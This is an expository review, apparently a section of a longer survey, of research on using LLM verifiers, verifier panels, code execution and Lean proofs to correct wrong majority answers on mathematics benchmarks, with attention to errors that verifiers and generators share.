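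Most of the votes that gpt-oss-120b overturned in the structured check were weak. Only 27 of the 169 were three-to-one splits, and the rest were mainly ties or cases where the leading answer had two votes out of four. The results are therefore little evidence of whether it would overturn a wrong answer with 50 votes out of 64. Λ is also an average over many problems, so a checker with an overall Λ of 47.5 can have a Λ near 1 on the problems that it misreads in the same way as the solver. On those problems, its verdict can't justify overturning any vote that isn't tied.

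### Mistakes that all the samples share

When all four samples give the same wrong answer, the method returns it without checking it. A check could detect the error but not correct it, because none of the samples has the right answer. For the small solvers, unanimous answers were wrong 2% of the time on GSM8K, 4% on MATH500 and 46% on JEEBench.

Agrawal and colleagues also sampled from three larger solvers on GSM8K, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Only one of their 1,082 unanimous answers was wrong. This suggests that unanimity is reliable on grade-school problems, but the JEEBench figure for the small solvers shows that it is much less reliable when the problems are hard for the solver. A checker also had little room to improve the larger solvers' results. Their samples disagreed in 88 of 1,170 instances, and only 24 of these had a wrong vote and a correct answer among the samples. Agrawal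 and colleagues therefore didn't run the checker on them, so all the gains come from weak solvers paired with a much stronger checker.

### Stronger generators make less obvious mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the generator is strong too. Fifteen models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, solved 2,347 mathematics problems and checked one another's solutions. The problems came from eight benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to the AIME. Each verifier wrote out a check before giving its verdict, and judged up to eight solutions from each generator for each problem, half of them wrong where possible.

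Verifiers rejected a much smaller share of wrong solutions when the generator was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on problems where each had made at least one mistake, so the drop isn't simply due to strong generators failing on harder problems. Qwen3-32B is from the same model family as the verifier, which may account for some of the drop, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend.

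A drop of this size would make weighted voting much less useful. Suppose each accepted solution counts as one vote and the verifier accepts every right solution. If it also accepts 32% of the wrong ones, it can overturn a wrong majority of up to about three to one, but if it accepts 83% of them, it can overturn only a majority of less than 1.2 to one.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of mistakes generators make. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other errors visible on the surface. Strong generators are more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so nothing later in the solution looks wrong. When a separate model classified the errors, it found fewer surface errors in stronger generators' solutions.

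A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, which the 15 models solved in 40% to 50% of attempts. On these problems, accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve problems. Accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected, so guessing gives 50%. On hard problems, solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, accuracy levelled off at around 65%. On easy problems, solved in 80% to 90% of attempts, accuracy rose fastest among verifiers that could solve at least nine out of ten such problems.

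This pattern arises partly because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Of the checks that wrongly rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39.1% contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. Checking a solution can be easier than finding one, but a verifier that works this way gains little from that.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard problems, and with strong generators, where neither verifier helped much. GPT-4o was valuable with weaker generators. On one set of fairly easy problems, keeping only the solutions it accepted reduced the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. These results agree with the large gains that Agrawal and colleagues found for small solvers, and suggest that a verifier's strength relative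 to the generator matters more than its strength alone.

### Checking proofs by frontier models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on the work of much stronger generators. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the best models available, wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Most of the solutions were proofs or other open-ended answers that a program can't check against a known result. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and marked 780 steps as wrong, including those that depended on an earlier mistake.

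Stronger verifiers did far better on these solutions. GPT-5 scored 85.8, gpt-oss-120b 74.6, Qwen2.5-72B 26.4 and Llama-3.3-70B 18.4. The score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on right steps and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a verifier that accepts everything scores zero. The weaker verifiers failed mainly by accepting almost every step. This weakness was not apparent on older tests. A 72-billion-parameter PRM from the Qwen team scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but only 37.3 here.

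In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open verifier, accepted the step. As verifiers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini's errors were therefore probably harder for any verifier to catch, and its low catch rate on its own solutions need not mean that it is unusually bad at checking its own work.

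Letting a verifier reason for longer also helped. The score of gpt-oss-120b rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. But voting among up to 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20b was hardly better than using one. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof requires working through its steps in order, which several rushed attempts can't replace. The voting result also shows that a verifier tends to repeat its own mistakes, because a vote would have removed many of them if they had varied between checks.

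The verifiers in *Hard2Verify* are more than a year old, but newer ones still fall short of experts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 20 models grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. People had planted errors in the solutions, and no model agreed with the expert grades as closely as two experts agreed with each other. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses research-level mathematics, experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted, and confirmed 67% to 83% of them, depending on the model.

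*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), however, found that the best cheap open models agreed with pass/fail grades as well as frontier models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Together with *Hard2Verify*, this suggests that a verifier must be highly capable to be useful at all, but that more capability beyond that level may add little.

### Separating strength from independence

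The checker that Agrawal and colleagues used came from a different family than all three solvers and was about 10 to 30 times as large. Its developer had also trained it to reason at length. They acknowledge that they can't tell which of these differences mattered. They compared only two checkers, the solver itself and a stronger model from another family, so independence could explain part of the gain. Lu and colleagues' comparison of families has the same weakness.

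A verifier from a different provider doesn't necessarily check better. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) compared two verifiers on programs with planted faults. One used the same model that had written the programs, and the other used a model from a different provider. The same-model verifier did better on 13 faults, the other did better on none, and they tied on 33. The paper notes that the two models may also have differed in capability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing providers.

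An experiment with four checkers could separate the two explanations. If Qwen2.5-7B is the solver, the checkers about as strong as the solver could be Qwen2.5-7B itself and Llama-3.1-8B, and the stronger checkers could be Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. All four would get the same samples, prompt and selection rule. Size is a poor measure of strength, so the researchers should first confirm that the two checkers at each level catch the same number of errors in solutions from a third model family. They should then repeat the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B as the solver, in case one family's checkers are better at judging solutions from every family.

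The most useful measure is how often each checker accepts the winning answer when the vote is wrong. These invented figures show how to read the results:

| Possible conclusion | Equal strength, same family | Equal strength, other family | Stronger, same family | Stronger, other family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength is enough | 40% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Strength and independence both help | 40% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
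| Strength leaves most shared errors in place | 40% | 15% | 35% | 5% |

The comparison of the two stronger checkers matters most, because a user who can run a strong verifier has to choose between them. Reliably distinguishing 15% from 5% would take roughly 140 wrong votes per checker, if each checker judged a separate set of problems. Agrawal and colleagues had between 71 and 138 correctable votes on each benchmark, so the experiment is feasible with a few times as many problems as they used.

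Existing data could give a first estimate. The kind of regression suggested for Lu and colleagues' results would also work on Zhou and colleagues' results if it compared verifiers of similar ability. Agrawal and colleagues plan to vary the checker's size within one family. That would show whether a stronger checker helps when the family stays the same, but they would also need an equally strong checker from another family to measure what independence adds.

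## What makes verifier errors less correlated with generator errors

The easiest way to check a solution again is to rerun the same verifier. A verifier that writes out its reasoning can reach a different verdict each time, so a system could require several acceptances in a row before returning a solution. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models how much this helps when the verifier has blind spots.

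Han gives each wrong solution its own probability α of passing a check, since some mistakes are obvious and others fool the verifier almost every time. Suppose that a solution is right with probability p before any check, and that right solutions always pass. The reliability after k checks is the probability that a solution is right once it has passed all of them:

1. A wrong solution passes all k checks with probability α^k.
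2. Let mₖ be the average of α^k over the generator's wrong solutions. A solution is then wrong and passes every check with probability (1 − p)mₖ.
3. A solution is right and passes every check with probability p. By Bayes' rule, the reliability is

rₖ = p / (p + (1 − p)mₖ).

If α is the same for every wrong solution, mₖ is simply α^k, and the reliability quickly approaches 100%. If α varies, mₖ shrinks more slowly, because the wrong solutions that pass the early checks are mostly the ones that will pass later checks too. In Han's example, half of the solutions are right, a check accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong solution have a correlation of 0.3. The last column follows from the same formulas:

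| Checks | Reliability if verdicts were independent | Reliability with correlation 0.3 | Share of the remaining wrong solutions that the latest check accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

After five checks, the system returns a wrong answer about 20 times as often as independence predicts.

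Reliability has a ceiling if the verifier never catches some mistakes. If these make up a share c of the wrong solutions, mₖ can't fall below c, so the reliability can't rise above p / (p + (1 − p)c). With p = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the ceiling is 91%, however many checks the system runs. The ceiling is hard to measure. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per solution weren't enough to distinguish mistakes that always pass from mistakes that pass 97% of the time, but fifty were. Two were enough for a rough estimate of the correlation.

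Extra checks can reduce reliability when the verifier sometimes rejects correct solutions. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones on average. Reliability peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty, because few correct solutions are convincing enough to pass every check.

Han tested the model only on simulated data. The model also describes successive accept-or-reject checks, so its percentages don't apply to weighted voting. Repeated checks have a similar limit in weighted voting, though, because averaging their scores removes random errors but not shared ones.

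### Panels of different verifiers

A second verifier helps more if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) simulated the favourable case, in which verifiers have separate blind spots. A simple classifier chose among ten answers, and each verifier accepted any answer to questions in a random region covering 70% of the possible questions. The system accepted an answer only if every verifier did. It replaced rejected answers with correct ones and used them to retrain the classifier.

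One verifier accepted 76% of the wrong answers, and a panel of four accepted 40%. Independent blind spots alone would have led the panel to accept 0.7⁴, or 24%, but the verifiers sometimes accepted other wrong answers too. After eight rounds of training, 14% of the answers delivered to the user were wrong with the panel, compared with 25% with one verifier. The panel needed four verifier calls per question. Checking a random 40% of the answers against the truth required fewer checks, but left 22% of the delivered answers wrong.

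Giving every verifier a veto also makes them reject more right answers as a group. Rajput and colleagues found that, on hard MATH problems, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong solutions. But it rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15% of the right ones. If four verifiers each independently rejected right solutions at that rate, 48% of right solutions would be vetoed.

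A weighted panel avoids the veto. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined up to 33 openly available reward models and prompted judges in a system called Weaver, which works as follows:

1. Convert each verifier's scores into accept-or-reject verdicts, using known answers to about 1% of the problems (5 to 10 of them) to set the thresholds.
2. Drop verifiers that accept or reject too many solutions to be informative.
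3. Estimate each remaining verifier's reliability from how often it agrees with the others.
4. Combine the verdicts by Bayes' rule and return the solution that is most likely to be right.

The third step needs no further labels. Let P be the share of solutions that are right, which the labelled problems provide. If verifier i accepts a share tᵢ of right solutions and a share fᵢ of wrong ones, and the verifiers err independently, two of them both accept a solution with probability

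P · t₁t₂ + (1 − P) · f₁f₂.

The system can count how often this happens without knowing which solutions are right. With at least three verifiers, it can estimate every t and f from the counts for all pairs and each verifier's overall acceptance rate, if most verifiers do better than chance.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on 100 solutions per problem from Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
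| --- | --- | --- |
| Single solution | 78.0% | 42.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | **93.4%** | **72.1%** |
| Pass@100 | 98.6% | 81.0% |

On MATH500, Weaver closed two thirds of the gap between the vote and the pass@100 ceiling. Its 18-point lead over the plain average overstates the value of the weights, because Weaver could also use more verifiers. When both methods used the same verifiers, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points across the benchmarks. Accuracy also depended on which verifiers were dropped. On MATH500, it was 93.4% after dropping verifiers that rejected most solutions, but 83.4%, about the same as the vote, after dropping verifiers that accepted most solutions.

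Shared errors can bias the estimates in the third step. Suppose that half of the solutions are right and that every verifier accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. If the verifiers err independently, any two of them both accept 34% of solutions. If they all accept the same wrong solutions, this rises to 42%. The extra agreement counts as skill in the equations, so each verifier's estimated accuracy is 91% instead of 80%, and the panel becomes more confident.

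In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often nine models from seven families made the same mistakes. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common label among 100 people as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective sample size of 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracies would reach about 94%.

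Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between them. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. Excluding one unstable method, weighting the judges by accuracy or by their patterns of agreement closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges on this task and three others.

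These tasks weren't mathematics, and people often disagreed about the sentence pairs, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective sample size was only 2.7.

Weaver's verifiers varied in accuracy much more than Kohli's judges, which helps explain why Kohli's result seems to conflict with Weaver's large gains. The success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points, so weights could greatly reduce the influence of the weak ones. Kohli's judges had error rates from 28% to 36%, so weighting could correct little. In either case, weighting can't correct a mistake that the good verifiers share.

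### Running code and substituting the answer

A verifier can avoid repeating a generator's mistake by checking the answer without redoing the step where the mistake happens. Take the equation 3x + 7 = 31 − x, whose solution is 6. A generator that often loses a sign might turn it into 2x = 24 and answer 12 in most of its samples. A program that substitutes 12 for x gets 43 on the left side and 19 on the right, so it rejects 12 regardless of how many votes that answer has.

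*ProgCo* (2025) asks a model to write such a test as a Python function that takes only the answer as input and checks it against the problem's conditions. The model then works through the function step by step instead of running it, so it can still make calculation errors. Substitution alone is still a weak test when the problem asks for a count or a largest value. *BiVerify* (2026) adds a forward check of the solution and accepts the solution only if it passes in both directions.

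Other systems use code to check the calculations in a solution. In *T1* (2025), such a filter removes solutions with calculation errors before a reward model scores the rest. With a 360-million-parameter generator, this method beat both the reward model alone and majority voting on MATH500. Small models make many arithmetic mistakes, so they probably gain more from the filter than stronger models would.

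*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights votes by the results of running code. A verifier writes a Python program for each solution, runs it and compares the output with the solution's answer. Solutions that pass this check count as ω votes instead of one. The paper uses the winning answer as a training label, but the same rule could select an answer for a user. In the ten-sample example from the start, six solutions gave 42 and three gave the right answer, 36. If only those three pass, 36 wins whenever ω is above 2.

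Running code removes calculation errors, but a model still decides what to calculate. If the program repeats the generator's mistake, the rule strengthens the wrong majority. In the earlier problem, Sara earns 4 dollars for each time she mows the lawn after the first four. A verifier could write a program that multiplies the total number of mowings by 4, and the result would match the generator's wrong answer even though the multiplication was correct.

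### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *Don't Trust: Verify* (2024) was an early attempt to use one to choose among a language model's answers, by translating and proving each candidate separately. Recent systems mostly use the proof assistant Lean 4. A typical system combines the problem and a candidate answer into a formal statement, and a model called a prover then tries to prove it.

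If Lean accepts a proof and the system forbids placeholders such as "sorry", which stand in for a missing proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions. This holds however unreliable the prover is and however persuasive its proof looks. The guarantee is much stronger than a reward model's score, but it covers only the formal statement, which may not match the original problem.

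Some systems use Lean for weaker or narrower checks. *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026) mainly selects the highest-ranked answer whose formal statement Lean can parse as meaningful, without requiring a proof. As the paper acknowledges, the answer can still be wrong, since "2 + 2 = 5" is also a meaningful statement. *Safe* (2025) translates individual steps of a solution into Lean. To check a change to an inequality, for example, it uses Lean to try to derive the new inequality from the old one. This can catch an invalid step, but a solution that misreads the problem and then reasons correctly can pass.

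Full proofs can improve on majority voting. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to translate 630 problems from MATH500 and two series of mathematics contests into Lean. Their system returned a proved answer if it found one, and otherwise the majority answer. With eight solutions per problem from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, majority voting was right 52.9% of the time. Adding a prover that tried the candidates one by one raised this to 55.6%, and a prover trained to consider all the candidates together raised it to 59.8%. The second prover could also propose numbers that weren't among the sampled answers, so part of its gain may have come from solving problems instead of choosing between answers.

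*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reported a less favourable result on 378 MATH500 problems with 32 solutions each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the solutions and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B translated them. The system proved at least one answer on only 28% of the problems. Returning the proved answer where there was one and the majority answer elsewhere was 89.1% accurate, compared with 91.0% for majority voting alone.

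The proofs were most reliable on problems where they added least to the vote. When the proved answers accounted for at least three quarters of the samples, the most common proved answer was right 96% of the time. In ten problems, an unproved answer had more votes than the proved one, and the proved answer was right in only one. Ten problems are too few to estimate how often trusting the proof over the vote would be a mistake.

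A missing proof is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The translation may have failed, Lean's library may lack a fact that the proof needs, or the prover may have run out of time. Bourigault and colleagues treat unproved answers as undecided for this reason. A specialised translator, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, raised the share of problems with a proof from 28% to 79%. With it, the system could answer about 48% of the problems with 98% accuracy and decline the rest.

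### When the translation repeats the mistake

From a manual audit of 45 examples, Bourigault and colleagues estimated that only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the original problem, so most of the proofs didn't show that the answer solved it. One person did the audit, so the figure is rough. In one case, the right answer was 129, but the formal statement was only that some number greater than 125 equals 129. Lean could also have proved the same statement with 131 in place of 129.

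A translation that omits a condition usually makes many answers provable, so a system can use conflicting answers to detect the omission. Lin and colleagues describe a problem in which children share 12 candies and each gets 4, so there are 3 children. The translation required only that the answer divide 12, and Lean accepted proofs of both 3 and 6. If a problem has only one right answer, such a conflict reveals an error, just as it does when a verifier accepts two different answers.

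This test flagged 1.8% of the problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.4% of the statements from three smaller, open translators. Across all runs with the open translators, Lin and colleagues collected 225 flagged statements and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra whether each was faithful. Both judges wrongly called 17 of them faithful, and both changed their verdicts when told that Lean had accepted two answers. The formal check had exposed errors that models from two companies shared. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) also found translation errors that every language model judge had missed, by evaluating formal statements numerically and looking for theorems that are only trivially true. These checks work only for statements that a computer can evaluate numerically or that already have a complete proof.

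The test still misses the worst case for voting, in which Lean can prove only the popular wrong answer. This could happen if the translator made the same mistake as most of the samples on the problem about Sara, and wrote that she earns 4 dollars for every mowing. The proof would be valid, so a system that gives proved answers more weight would strengthen the wrong majority.

Showing the translator a wrong answer doesn't seem to cause such errors. Lin and colleagues had each open translator formalise every problem twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and found no clear difference in how often the test flagged the statements. But a translator could still misread a problem for the same reason as the generator. In the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the translator came from a different developer than the generators, while Bourigault and colleagues' main translator and generator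 were both Qwen models. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell whether using models from different developers affected how many misreadings they shared.

### What each remedy costs and which shared errors it removes

| Remedy | Main extra cost | Shared errors it can remove | Shared errors that can remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the same verifier again | One check per repeat | None, only random lapses | Every mistake the verifier regularly accepts |
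| Panel of different verifiers | One check per verifier and solution | Mistakes that only some verifiers accept | Mistakes that most verifiers accept |
| Running code on the calculations | A short program per solution | Arithmetic and algebra mistakes | Wrong methods and misread problems |
| Substituting the answer back | One program per problem, run on each answer | Mistakes that lead to an answer violating a condition | Misread conditions, and conditions that are hard to test |
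| Proof assistant | A translation and a search for a proof | Any mistake, if the translation is faithful | Misreadings that the translation repeats |

A large panel takes a lot of compute because every verifier has to score every solution. Weaver needed about 35 exaFLOPs (35 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) per problem on GPQA. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a single verifier of 400 million parameters to imitate the panel's scores. The version with this verifier needed only about 1 exaFLOP per problem and kept 98.2% of the panel's accuracy. However, the small verifier also learns any mistakes that the panel makes.

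Substitution needs only one run per distinct answer, however many solutions there are. If 64 solutions give five different answers, a model writes one test and the computer runs it five times, while a panel of nine verifiers must make 576 judgements to score every solution. Substitution is therefore a sensible first check for equations and other problems with explicit conditions.

Proofs take more computation because the prover has to search for them. When Lin and colleagues tried the candidates one at a time, the prover generated up to 104,700 tokens per problem. The prover that processed the candidates together reached the same accuracy with 16,400. The extra computation is easier to justify when the problem is already close to formal language, as in algebra or number theory, than for a word problem, where the generator's most likely mistake may be misreading the question.
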